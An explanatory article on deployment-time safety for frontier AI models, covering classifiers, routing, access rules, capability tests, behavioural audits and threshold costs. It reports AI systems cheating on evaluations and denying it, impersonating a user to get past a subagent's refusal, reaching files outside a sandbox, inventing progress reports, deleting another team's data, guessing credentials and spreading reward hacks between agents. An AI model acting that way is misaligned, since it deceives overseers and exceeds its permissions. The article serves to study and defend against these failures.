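# Deployment-time safety for frontier AI models: locating failures and restricting or routing around them

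## What it means to deploy around a failure

Deployment-time safety is the practice of making a finished artificial intelligence (AI) model safer to use by controlling what happens around it, without changing the model itself. The term applies mainly to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. These models have many useful skills and a few that could do serious damage, such as breaking into computer networks or helping to design a pathogen. A developer that discovers such a problem can retrain the model to try to remove it, or can find out where the problem arises and block, reroute, limit or monitor those cases, so that people can keep using the model for everything else.

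### The model and the system around it

A language model is essentially a very large set of numbers, its weights, which stay fixed after training. The same weights serve a pupil's homework question and a security engineer's request for attack code. But customers of a commercial service never use the weights alone. The service first combines their request with a system prompt, a block of standing instructions from the developer or from the business that runs the application. An automatic check may screen the request before it reaches the model, and another may screen the answer before it reaches the user. A router can pass the request to a different model. Some models work as agents, taking actions through tools, often over many steps. For these, the developer also chooses the tools and sets permissions for each. Monitors look for suspicious patterns across conversations, and access rules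 determine who may use which version. A guardrail is any automatic check in this chain that can block or change the model's input, output or actions.

Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are an unusually clear example of this arrangement, because their developer, Anthropic, offers one model under two sets of safeguards. When Anthropic launched them on 9 June 2026, it opened Fable 5 to everyone and limited Mythos 5 to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Fable's traffic is screened by classifiers, separate AI models that judge whether an exchange falls in a restricted category, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers what they flag. By Anthropic's early count, Opus 4.8 stepped in during fewer than 5 percent of sessions. Mythos 5 ran without the cybersecurity safeguards, and Anthropic also planned to offer selected biologists a version with the biology and chemistry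 safeguards off and the cybersecurity safeguards on. Later versions kept the pairing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1 describes "two configurations" of one model, and its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research can apply for Mythos through verification programmes.

Refusing or rerouting prompts makes it harder to evaluate a model separately from the system it is deployed in. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because some of their test prompts were refused or sent to Opus 4.8. On the ProgramBench benchmark, the fallback rate was 100 percent. Scores from such tests measure the two models and the switch between them, so they are little help in judging what Fable's weights can do. Some evaluators also withheld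 their private test questions because Anthropic had begun to keep all traffic to these models for 30 days.

### Stopping the harm without fixing the cause

The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) distinguishes model-level safeguards from system-level ones. (The Forum is an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.) Model-level safeguards change the model's parameters (its weights) through training or later fine-tuning. System-level safeguards monitor, filter or restrict the model's inputs and outputs without changing its parameters. Training-time safety consists of model-level safeguards, while deployment-time safety consists of system-level safeguards and the rules on access and permissions.

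In Anthropic's launch tests, Fable 5 made no progress on a set of offensive cybersecurity tasks when it was set to block flagged requests outright. Mythos 5 has the same weights, and Anthropic called its cybersecurity capabilities the strongest of any model in the world. The underlying skill was therefore present in both products, but classifiers blocked access to it in Fable 5. Nobody in those tests tried to get around the safeguards, so the result shows that the design can work but not how well it would withstand an attack.

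Deployment-time safety leaves the cause of a failure unfixed. The model can still do the harmful thing, but the system stops it from doing so. A jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets past a model's safeguards, therefore exposes abilities that were there all along, and a thief who copied the weights would get the model without its classifiers or access rules. In exchange, the developer gains the flexibility to lift a restriction for one group of customers and keep it for another, or to replace a faulty classifier without changing the main model.

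Changing the weights doesn't guarantee that a failure is fixed either. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges in its June 2025 report, *Frontier Mitigations*, that current safety training changes surface behaviour but leaves the underlying capabilities in place, and that a few dozen harmful examples can sometimes undo it. A model trained to refuse is therefore more like a model behind a classifier than it might seem, because both keep the underlying capability.

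### Where a failure can be local

Working around a failure requires localising it, that is, finding out which requests, actions, components or users it affects and which it does not.

Some failures are limited to one kind of request. Models of the Mythos class are very good at writing exploits, programs that take advantage of a flaw in someone else's software. Other requests, such as translating a contract, don't carry this danger, so a classifier that detects exploit requests can address the risk without most customers noticing. However, harmful requests can be hard to distinguish from legitimate ones because cybersecurity is dual use, meaning it can serve either purpose. An engineer looking for a flaw to fix may type the same sentence as a criminal looking for one to exploit.

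In other cases the failure lies in a component or an action. Suppose a coding agent occasionally deletes files that its user wanted to keep. Almost any instruction could lead to this, so sorting requests into safe and unsafe would help very little. But every such accident involves a delete operation, so the developer can withhold permission to delete, make the agent ask a person first, or run it in a sandbox, a closed-off environment where mistakes cannot reach anything important. The Frontier Model Forum lists restricted file-system permissions and human approval for running code among such controls. These controls limit the damage even if every other safeguard has failed, and they don't require anyone to guess what the model or the user intended.

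Whether a model's behavior counts as a failure may also depend on who is using it and where. Discussing a pathogen's characteristics in detail is ordinary work for a verified vaccine researcher, but the same request from an anonymous user is a concern. An error rate that is acceptable in a drafting tool could be intolerable in a power station's control room. Restricting a model to certain users requires telling users apart, which can be impossible. On 12 June 2026, three days after the launch of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, US export controls required Anthropic to keep both models from foreign nationals. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after the government lifted the controls.

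Real failures often combine these. Exploit writing is a kind of request, but it is chiefly dangerous when the request comes from someone nobody has vetted, which is why Mythos exists. Some failures can't be isolated. If a model were subtly dishonest on every subject and with every user, a classifier could block the bad cases only by blocking all use of the model, so the developer would have to retrain it or keep it off the market.

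### The order of the work

The work falls into seven steps, each of which depends on the ones before it.

1. Locate the failure. Testers, users and monitoring tools turn up bad cases, and the developer establishes what those cases have in common.
2. Draw the boundary. The developer decides which cases to restrict, and how many probably harmless ones to give up for the sake of safety. Anthropic restricted most biology and chemistry requests to Fable 5, a boundary it admitted was too broad, because it wanted to release the model soon.
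3. Detect the restricted cases while the model runs. Two figures describe how well a detector does this: its recall, the share of truly harmful cases that it flags, and its false positive rate, the share of harmless cases that it flags by mistake. Raising recall usually brings more false positives with it.
4. Restrict or route. The system refuses the request, hands it to another model, withholds a tool, or waits for a person to approve.
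5. Monitor what gets through. Some misuse shows only across many conversations. With agents, a monitor may also read the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before it answers or acts.
6. Test and repair. Testers try to defeat the safeguards, and the developer mends what they break. In June 2026 Amazon researchers found a way past Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards; Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99 percent of cases, and that also flagged more harmless coding requests than before.
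7. Decide whether to retrain. At some point the restrictions may cost too much, or leak too much, and the developer has to change the model or withhold it.

In practice, the work returns to earlier steps. In the June repair, for example, a fix to a detector (step 6) moved the boundary (step 2), which changed what ordinary programmers could get from the model. The question of retraining can also come up at any time, including before release.

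### From staged release to layered defences

Developers used most of these tools separately before anyone described them as a set. One early practice was staged release, in which a developer gives a new model to a few users and widens access while learning how they use it. OpenAI did something similar with GPT-2 in 2019. Content filters became common along with chatbots, and OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 described how the company built a classifier for unwanted content. When these precautions fell short, the remedy was to withdraw the whole system. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of its toxic output, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model that made things up, after three days.

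*Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, noted that both shutdowns caused little disruption because hardly anyone had yet built anything on the models. It warned that a developer whose model ran inside hospitals or energy companies would hesitate far longer, and therefore set out responses that stop short of shutdown. The paper borrowed its method from incident response in cybersecurity. It assumed that testing before release will miss things, because attackers find new forms of misuse and outsiders find ways to get more out of a model after its release. It sorted the possible responses into five classes.

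| Class of correction | What the developer can do |
|---|---|
| User-based restrictions | Block particular people or groups, or keep a list of approved users who retain access when others lose it |
| Access frequency limits | Cap the number of prompts per hour, of end users, or of applications built on the model |
| Capability or feature restrictions | Filter outputs, shorten the text the model can handle at once, limit how far it acts by itself |
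| Use case restrictions | Prohibit high-stakes applications, or cut the model off from tools such as web browsing |
| Shutdown | Withdraw the model from the market, disconnect its power, or destroy it |

The classes overlap with the three kinds of locality, and developers can combine them. The capability restrictions class includes attempts to remove a dangerous skill through fine-tuning, which fits awkwardly because fine-tuning changes the weights and so counts as training-time safety under the Forum's later definition.

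O'Brien and colleagues built a four-stage process around the toolbox: preparation, monitoring and analysis, execution, and recovery with follow-up. Most of the hard thinking belongs in preparation, when the developer models the threats, sets the thresholds that will trigger a response, decides who has authority to act, and agrees on fallbacks with customers who cannot tolerate an interruption. In one example, the trigger is evidence that someone is using the model to design a dangerous new pathogen. The developer calls an emergency meeting, keeps the model running only for safety-critical customers, and moves everyone else to the previous generation until it has dealt with the problem. Fable's fallback to Opus 4.8 uses the same basic idea, but it runs all the time and applies to individual requests.

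The paper also noted that corrections of this sort work only while the developer controls access to the model, which is still true. Most of these restrictions can't be enforced on an open-weight model, because anyone can download the weights and run the model without the restrictions.

Since then, developers have increasingly treated such measures as permanent parts of a product rather than mainly as emergency tools. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) discusses deployment corrections as one part of a wider defence. Incident response remains a separate category, which the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) defines as containing, mitigating and recovering from an incident once someone has identified it. The Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* groups everyday defences by what they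 act on. Capability limitation and behavioural alignment change the model, through its training data or its trained responses. Detection and intervention covers classifiers, human review and the actions that follow a flag. Access control covers vetting, staged release, permissions and sandboxes. A further group helps outsiders defend themselves, for instance by sharing information about threats.

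Developers stack these because none is reliable alone, an approach engineers call defence in depth. Fable 5 launched with trained refusals, classifiers and after-the-fact analysis of misuse patterns. If two checks each miss one harmful request in ten, and they fail for unrelated reasons, only one in a hundred gets past both. But a disguise that fools one check may well fool the other, and then considerably more get through. The Forum's report therefore describes testing safeguards in combination as well as singly, since parts that each work correctly can still leave a gap between them.

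## Finding out where a model fails

A developer can guard only against failures it knows about, so the first step is to find them. Developers and outside testers measure dangerous skills one field at a time, run automated audits of general behaviour, look through real conversations, and compare models on the same tasks. These methods overlap less than one might expect, and several of them missed some of the most instructive failures of 2026.

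### Dangerous skills, with the safeguards off

A capability test measures what a model can do in one field, such as cybersecurity or biology, when no safeguards block it, so testers switch the classifiers off. For the September 2026 system card, Anthropic ran its cybersecurity tests on Mythos 5.1 and reported no results for Fable 5.1, whose scores nearly match those of its fallback model.

One test used 50 groups of crashes in version 147 of the Firefox browser, all since fixed in later versions. A crash is a sign of a flaw, but turning it into a working exploit takes considerable skill. Each model had to pick a promising crash, use it to run its own code, and copy a secret file with that code. Each got five attempts per group, or 250 in all. Mythos 5.1 produced 245 working exploits, against 221 for Mythos 5 and 131 for Opus 5, the most capable model in Anthropic's ordinary range at the time.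 Opus 5 got at least halfway in 87 percent of its attempts, so its failures usually came in the later stages.

Anthropic also asked the models to find new flaws in fully patched open-source software and exploit them. All three found flaws in between 78.7 and 80.0 percent of trials, but Mythos 5.1 gained control of what the program did next on 17 targets, Mythos 5 on 13 and Opus 5 on four. The newest model's added danger therefore comes much more from exploiting flaws than from finding them. This helps in deciding what to restrict, because exploiting flaws is one specific activity within a very large subject.

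The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, works in the same way. For *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI staff built a simulated company network without deliberately planting a way in, and tested OpenAI models on it with their cyber safeguards disabled. Both models named in the title solved it. AISI cautions that the results do not reflect how the models perform with safeguards on, as in public deployment.

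Capability tests cover only the fields that someone thought to test, and the setting is artificial. Anthropic's Firefox test, for example, left out the browser's own sandbox, which a real attacker would also have to defeat. The models may also cheat. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. According to 茄子's *最新安全评估报告* (2026), five models from OpenAI and Anthropic tried to cheat in 7.8 to 14.1 percent of their 475 runs each in AISI's cybersecurity tests, for instance by searching the internet for a published solution or attacking systems outside the task. The models did not always admit to cheating when researchers asked them afterwards. A model that copies an answer looks more skilled than it is, so AISI's staff review the runs before publishing results.

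### Behaviour across many situations

Cheating is a tendency rather than a skill, and developers look for tendencies with a behavioural audit. In Anthropic's audit, an AI investigator sets up situations and tries to get the model under test to behave badly. It works from about 2,100 scenario descriptions, mostly handwritten, that range from attempted misuse to routine office work. The investigator can write the system prompt, play the user, invent tools and their results, and rewind the conversation to try something else. It can also give the model a real computer in a sandbox. Anthropic used two investigators, Mythos 5 and a variant of it without safeguards, and ran roughly 4,100 sessions on each model tested.

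A judge model then scores every session on several dozen kinds of behaviour, including sycophancy (excessive praise or agreement), false claims of completion and reckless use of tools. It applies nearly all of these scores whatever the session was about, so a conversation about personal finance is also scored for political propaganda. The absolute scores therefore mean little, and Anthropic uses them mainly to compare models. Overall, Mythos 5.1 scored slightly worse than Opus 5 and better than Mythos 5. It was more likely than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it couldn't verify, but less likely than earlier models to ignore an explicit constraint or report unfinished work as done. A breakdown like this helps a developer choose a remedy, such as having the surrounding system check authorisation if the model believes anyone who claims to have it.

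Anthropic lists seven blind spots in the audit. The audit has thin coverage of very long tasks, of several agents working together, of languages other than English and of tasks that are impossible without breaking the rules. It also doesn't look for subtle changes in behaviour after a jailbreak. Simulated scenarios may not unfold as real ones would, and flaws in a sandbox can tip the model off that it is being tested. OpenAI researchers write that such awareness has already influenced the results of behavioural tests.

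The audit can also miss rare behaviour, which Anthropic considers an inherent limit of the method. If a behaviour never appears in 4,100 independent sessions, its true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,400, by the usual rule of dividing three by the number of trials for 95 percent confidence. At that rate, it could occur about 700 times a day in a service that handles a million sessions daily. Even this bound is optimistic, because the audit's scenarios are not a random sample of real use.

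An outside partner testing Fable 5.1 found one such rare case. The model was working in a sandbox but could send code to a compiler outside it. In one of thousands of trials, it used the compiler to fetch files it should not have been able to reach. The partner then searched its earlier records and found that Fable 5 had done the same thing. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity because the model hid nothing and altered nothing outside the test. But the company acknowledges that its own evaluations missed both this case and the more serious break-ins during cybersecurity tests that it disclosed in 2026, all of which external evaluators caught.

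### Real conversations

Real users create situations that nobody would think to script. Anthropic runs an automated monitor over its internal traffic. In fewer than 0.01 percent of the responses checked, Fable 5.1 had worked around a restriction to finish a task. In one case, a subagent (a second agent working under the first) refused to post a code review without a direct order from the user. Fable 5.1 then started another subagent and posed as the user, claiming to have written the comments personally. An automatic permission check blocked the command.

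Searching the public's conversations is harder because there are so many and nobody knows in advance what to look for. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses AI judges to search past ChatGPT conversations, where users' settings allow it, for ones in which the user becomes more frustrated or upset. The judges then assess whether something ChatGPT did might have caused the change, and group the cases by theme. Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were roughly twice as likely to contain a violation of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave.

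The judges found many failures that a test designer might have missed. One user felt an earthquake and asked where it was centred; ChatGPT confidently described a different earthquake and stuck to its answer when challenged. Another user asked for a spreadsheet macro to delete some data, without making the scope clear, and got one that deleted entire rows. In a third conversation, ChatGPT promised to work in the background, which it couldn't do, and then made up progress reports. OpenAI compared the judges with human experts' labels and found that stronger models did better, with GPT-5 outperforming o3 and o3 outperforming o1.

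This search depends on somebody being unhappy, so it is likely to miss failures that users enjoy, such as flattery or competent help with a crime. Sheahan describes a possible romance scam that was discovered only because the messages the user wanted rewritten sounded distressed, and calls the discovery fortunate. The search also finds failures only after they have done harm, as with the owner of the spreadsheet, who had already lost the data.

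Developers can find some failures before release by giving a new model real conversations from its predecessor. OpenAI's production evaluations do this, and they revealed a failure in GPT-5.1 that OpenAI staff named "Calculator Hacking". The model used its web browser tool to do arithmetic, then behaved as if it had searched the web. According to OpenAI, as quoted by the forum user Jayjader, a training bug had rewarded superficial use of web tools. The test conversations all came from GPT-5 traffic, yet they revealed a failure that was new in GPT-5.1. It still reached users, and made up most of GPT-5.1's deceptive behaviour in deployment.

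*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a later OpenAI paper, uses simulated deployment to estimate how often each kind of misbehaviour will occur. Where the true rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, the simulation predicted the new rate better than the previous rate did in 8 of 11 comparisons, and better than a set of deliberately difficult prompts did in 4 of 4. Models suspected they were being tested about as often in the simulation as in real use, which removes one of the main weaknesses of scripted audits. The simulation relies on old traffic, so it misses the requests people will make once they learn a new model can do more.

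People who don't work for the developers have to rely on what users post in public. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 such reports about AI agents from sites including GitHub and Hacker News and sorts them with an AI classifier. About 43 percent involve overeagerness, 17 percent destructive actions and 9 percent sycophancy. The classifier rated 3.4 percent of the incidents as severe. Nobody has verified the reports or counted the sessions that went well, so the collection is better evidence of the kinds of failure than of their frequency.

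### The same tasks, many models

A developer that finds cheating in its own model can look at published results to see whether other models cheat as much. The AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It publishes results for many models on 17 benchmarks, and Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data. The tracker's cheating benchmark covers 20 models and scores each by the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

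*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) counts an agent as cheating if it interferes with how its work is scored, meets the letter of a goal while defeating its purpose, or oversteps a limit that it ought to observe. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a storage area shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

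The rates below come from Gray Swan's own page and, for Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash, from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
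| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Cheating rates vary enormously even among Google DeepMind's own models. Evidently a developer can build a capable agent that doesn't cheat often, and AISI likewise thinks the rate depends heavily on how the developer trains the model. For a customer, the practical lesson may be to pick a different model.

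An average score doesn't show where a model fails, however. A model with a score of 8 percent might cheat every time in two of the 25 scenarios and never in the others, or it might cheat occasionally in all of them. The developer could restrict two kinds of task in the first case, but would have nothing in particular to restrict in the second.

### Whether a detector could learn the boundary

That difference determines whether a developer can deploy around a failure. To find out, the developer can collect bad cases along with harmless ones that look similar, train a detector on them using only the information it would have while the model runs, and test it on fresh examples. If the detector separates the bad cases from the harmless ones reasonably well, the failure is concentrated enough to restrict. If it can catch the bad cases only by also flagging most of the harmless ones, the failure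 is diffuse.

Exploit writing is limited to a fairly narrow range of requests. The request, the code and the target all show signs of it, and Fable 5.1's classifiers fired consistently across every cybersecurity capability test that Anthropic ran. Only borderline dual-use requests are hard to classify.

Cheating is much more diffuse. It can occur in any task that has a check to pass, and the user's request is usually harmless. It may be hard to detect even with the whole transcript. Anthropic reports that in complex computer tasks, its classifiers often could not tell whether an action counted as cheating. In a set of training environments shared by several recent Claude models, the company flagged attempts to cheat in roughly 20 to 28 percent of episodes. Attempts that earned a reward were far rarer, at about 0.06 percent for Mythos 5.1 in a large family of coding environments. A guardrail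 that blocked every task in which an agent might try to cheat would block most coding work.

False claims of completion also occur on any subject, but they leave better evidence. A detector can compare the agent's final report with the record of what it did. Anthropic's classifier for such contradictions, tuned to flag only clear cases, flagged 0.18 percent of Mythos 5.1's episodes in the shared environments. The developer can therefore identify these failures from the transcript but not from the request, so only after the work is done. The comparison fails when the record doesn't show whether a claim is true, as when an agent says it read a report carefully.

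Flattery is even harder to detect. "This is a strong business plan" may be flattery or a fair opinion, depending on the plan. To tell the difference, a detector would have to judge business plans at least as well as the model it is checking.

A diffuse failure may still have concentrated parts. No classifier could identify in advance every task in which an agent will cheat, but requiring human approval for deletions would have stopped the agent in Gray Swan's example.

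### When training spreads a failure

All of this assumes that a failure stays roughly where the testers found it. The main reason to doubt that is emergent misalignment, in which a model learns a narrow kind of bad behaviour in training and then misbehaves in ways that the training never touched. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) produced it under realistic conditions in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a pretrained model knowledge of ways to cheat, then trained it on some of the environments that Anthropic uses for its real products. They used reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model tries tasks and receives a reward for success. Learning to cheat in these environments could lead to what the researchers call egregious misalignment. Ordinary safety training on chat-style prompts then made the model behave well in chat-style tests,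 but the misalignment persisted in agentic tasks, so a developer that tested only conversations would have missed it. InternetUA mentions another Anthropic study, from August 2026, in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour.

Anthropic found a milder example while training Mythos 5.1. A small fraction of the computer-use tasks opened on a login screen but gave the model no password, so training rewarded it for guessing common passwords or creating new access keys. Anthropic then built a separate test that excluded the faulty training tasks. In that test, all of its production models tried to obtain credentials on every attempt, and Mythos 5.1 went on to more serious tampering in about 20 percent of attempts. Yet Anthropic's classifier for credential misuse never flagged Mythos 5.1 in a fixed set of older training environments. Anthropic then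 carried out a wider review and found that around half of the computer-use environments rewarded cheating or left an opening for it. It removed them from future training runs until it could improve them.

More variety in training may make this problem worse, even though each faulty task then counts for less. Suppose a training run has 10,000 rewarded attempts. A trick that works in only one environment earns at most about 1,000 rewards if there are 10 environments, and about 10 if there are 1,000. A general habit of working out what the grader rewards can earn all 10,000 in either case, so greater variety gives it an advantage over every specialised trick. In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, even very rare reward-seeking comes to dominate by the end of training if there is enough variety. The variety required, plotted against how rare reward-seeking is at the start, follows a roughly straight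 line on logarithmic scales. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, which van der Weij and colleagues published in December 2026, makes a similar prediction for training with a fixed amount of computing power.

These are predictions from models of training, and the evidence from real systems is mixed. At the start of reinforcement learning, Mythos 5.1 wrote about a grader in most of its longer coding episodes, even when the prompt didn't mention one. But the rate stayed fairly constant during training, and Anthropic thinks most of these episodes involved no attempt to game the grader. If reward-seeking came to dominate, restriction would work poorly against it, because it would appear in any task that looked as if it was being scored.

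### When behaviour changes after release

Tests before release also depend on the tested model being the one people will use. That is broadly true today because the weights stay fixed. The Oxford AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (January 2026) considers what would happen if models kept learning from their users. People who object to a refusal often have a legitimate reason, so a coding assistant that learned from their reactions might gradually stop refusing, without anyone attacking it. Its safety test results would then no longer describe the model in use. Frontier models were not yet learning this way at scale when the piece was published.

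A model's behaviour can change even when its weights don't, because it also depends on what the model reads. *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, from the safety research organisation Redwood Research, argues that a model could start out with mostly benign motives and acquire dangerous ones during deployment. An instance working on an unusually ambitious real task might adopt a harmful goal that no test had prompted. Other instances could pick it up from shared code, memory files or the internet, or the first instance might tamper with their instructions. Redwood cites the period when xAI's Grok often called itself "MechaHitler" on X as an example of a strange trait spreading this way. Testers could miss the goal without being fooled, because it might not exist yet when they examine the model. Redwood considers the serious version quite unlikely with current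 models, which are still poor at stealth and long-term planning, but expects that obstacle to disappear soon.

Cheating, a less sinister trait, already spreads this way in experiments. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone cheated 94 percent of the time after seeing a cheat that had been accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. Testing agents one at a time would have missed nearly all of this, and Anthropic lists multi-agent work among the blind spots of its audit.

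### Whether monitoring can keep up

A map of a model's failures doesn't have to stay right forever, because developers can keep monitoring and redraw it when something new turns up. Decent evidence supports this. Anthropic noticed the password guessing through manual review fairly early in the training run, and the partner that caught Fable 5.1 fetching files also closed the hole the model had used. Such discoveries accumulate while the weights stay fixed, and Sheahan's results suggest that better models will make better judges.

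The same cases also show that corrections can come late. Nobody noticed when Fable 5 used the file-fetching trick, and the partner found out only after a second model had used it too. Oxford AIGI adds that a model that learns while in use would also learn from continuous testing, and might learn to pass the tests.

Vaid's experiments test the reply more directly, because some of the cheats were caught. After an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat, 34 percent of the agents that saw it cheated anyway. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat also cheated 70 percent of the time on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32 percent for agents that had seen no cheat before. A monitor that only labels bad work is therefore not enough for a team of agents. The operator would probably have to delete the cheat from the shared record before other agents read it, and restart any that already had.

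Some critics reject the reply for models that routinely work around their instructions. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, welcomes OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents but does not accept it as a medium- or long-term answer, because the models will get better at escaping. That objection is strongest where one missed case could do great damage. It has less force for failures like calculator hacking, where each instance does little harm and leaves a trace in the tool log, so it is acceptable for a developer to find the pattern after a few thousand examples. A successful attack on a power grid would also reveal a failure, but only after the damage was done, so restrictions on that kind of request have to be in place before anyone has seen the failure happen.

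## Deciding what to restrict and how wide a margin to leave

Some restrictions have to be in place before any harm occurs, so someone must write down in advance which requests the system should and shouldn't answer, in enough detail to train a classifier. Capability tests don't settle this, because they measure what a model can do, not which uses of its capabilities to allow.

### Who gains more, the attacker or the defender

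Anthropic published a boundary of this kind for cybersecurity in July 2026, after Fable 5 returned from its suspension. The boundary sorts requests into four categories.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware; sabotaging a water or power system | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing; developing an exploit | Block until Anthropic can limit access to people it trusts |
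| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems; finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but still block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging; patching known flaws | Allow, apart from mistakes |

Because cybersecurity is dual use, Anthropic asks whether attackers or defenders gain more from a given skill. It prohibits help with ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files until the victim pays and has little defensive value. Evading antivirus software is one of the harder cases, since security teams regularly practise it. Anthropic still prohibits help with it because the potential harm is high and the technique is common in real attacks.

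High-risk dual use includes the daily work of penetration testers, whom companies hire to break into their systems and report how they did it. Their requests therefore look like an attacker's. The work is legitimate because the client has given permission, but a classifier that sees only the conversation can't confirm this, so Fable 5 blocks these requests for everyone.

A request's purpose matters more than its subject. For example, Anthropic prohibits writing or debugging malware but treats reverse-engineering it as benign, because that is core defensive work.

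### What the attacker could do anyway

The policy also considers uplift, which is how much more a malicious user can do with the model than with other available tools. On this basis, Anthropic classes the search for a software vulnerability as low-risk dual use if other widely available models can find it, and as high-risk if they can't. Blocking low-risk searches would barely slow attackers, who could use another model, but would deprive defenders of a chance to fix the flaw. Anthropic also cites the security community's long-held view that defenders gain more than attackers when someone finds a flaw and discloses it responsibly. It makes no such allowance for exploits, and blocks their automatic generation.

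The uplift a model provides can change over time. In an example meant for grading jailbreaks, Anthropic imagines a model that finds Log4Shell, a well-known flaw in widely used logging software. In December 2021, the uplift would have been large, assuming no other tool could find the flaw. Today every scanner detects it, so a model that found it would provide no uplift.

Developers will therefore need to redraw the boundary as other tools improve, perhaps soon. According to SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*, Anthropic predicted at Fable 5's launch that other companies could release models of this class with fewer protections within six to 12 months. A drawback of measuring uplift this way is that one careless developer can weaken the case for everyone else's restrictions, because once a model with poor safeguards is widely available, every other model provides less uplift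 by comparison.

### The safety margin

A classifier can't place every request in the right category, so Anthropic sets its classifiers to trigger on any request that doesn't look very clearly safe. These include some requests that Anthropic knows are probably harmless, which it calls the safety margin. The margin covers much of the low-risk category and some of the benign one. To users, the margin looks like a refusal to help with something reasonable.

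The margin catches harmful requests that look milder than they are. It also limits the harm from weak jailbreaks, because a user who gets slightly past the boundary can get answers only to requests that were probably harmless anyway. Anthropic considers the bypass that Amazon researchers found in June one of these weak jailbreaks. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could also identify the vulnerabilities that Fable 5 identified for the researchers.

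Anthropic left a much wider margin for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. The underlying model was more dangerous than its predecessors, and the company wanted to make the model's other abilities widely available without waiting for more precise classifiers.

Telling users when a classifier has fired also tends to widen the margin, because attackers can then test what gets through. Anthropic faced this problem with a separate safeguard meant to stop people from using Fable 5 to develop competing frontier models. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by thezvi, recounts that the company first planned to weaken the model's answers to such requests without telling the user, and expected this to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. After an angry reaction, it reversed the decision within 48 hours and made the intervention visible, warning that this would mean more false positives while it improved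 the classifiers. thezvi thinks the reversal was right even if the visible version fires ten times as often, because far more users would otherwise worry that the model was secretly giving them weaker answers.

### What a threshold costs

Because harmful requests are rare, a wide margin can catch far more harmless requests than harmful ones. If 100 of a service's 1,000,000 sessions are harmful, a detector with 99 percent recall and a 1 percent false positive rate catches 99 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless sessions, so only 99 of its 10,098 flags, or about one in 100, are correct.

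A classifier typically produces a score, and the developer chooses the threshold above which the system blocks a request. Lowering the threshold widens the margin. The table shows the same million sessions at three settings, and the middle setting is the example above. The rates are invented for illustration.

| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate | Harmful sessions missed | Harmless sessions flagged | Flags that are right |
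|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (narrow margin) | 80% | 0.1% | 20 | 1,000 | 7.4% |
| Medium | 99% | 1% | 1 | 9,999 | 1.0% |
| Low (wide margin) | 99.9% | 5% | 0.1 on average | 49,995 | 0.2% |

Lowering the threshold from high to medium stops 19 more harmful sessions and blocks about 9,000 more harmless ones, or roughly 470 for each harmful session stopped. Lowering it from medium to low stops, on average, less than one more harmful session and blocks another 40,000 harmless ones, or about 44,000 for each harmful session stopped.

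Whether this is worth it depends on the stakes. Suppose blocking a harmless request does damage *C*, answering a harmful one does damage *H*, and a given request has probability *p* of being harmful. Blocking it makes sense when *p* × *H* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *C* / (*C* + *H*). If answering a harmful request does 10,000 times as much damage as blocking a harmless one, the developer should block any request with more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful. If it does a million times as much damage, the threshold falls to about one in a million.

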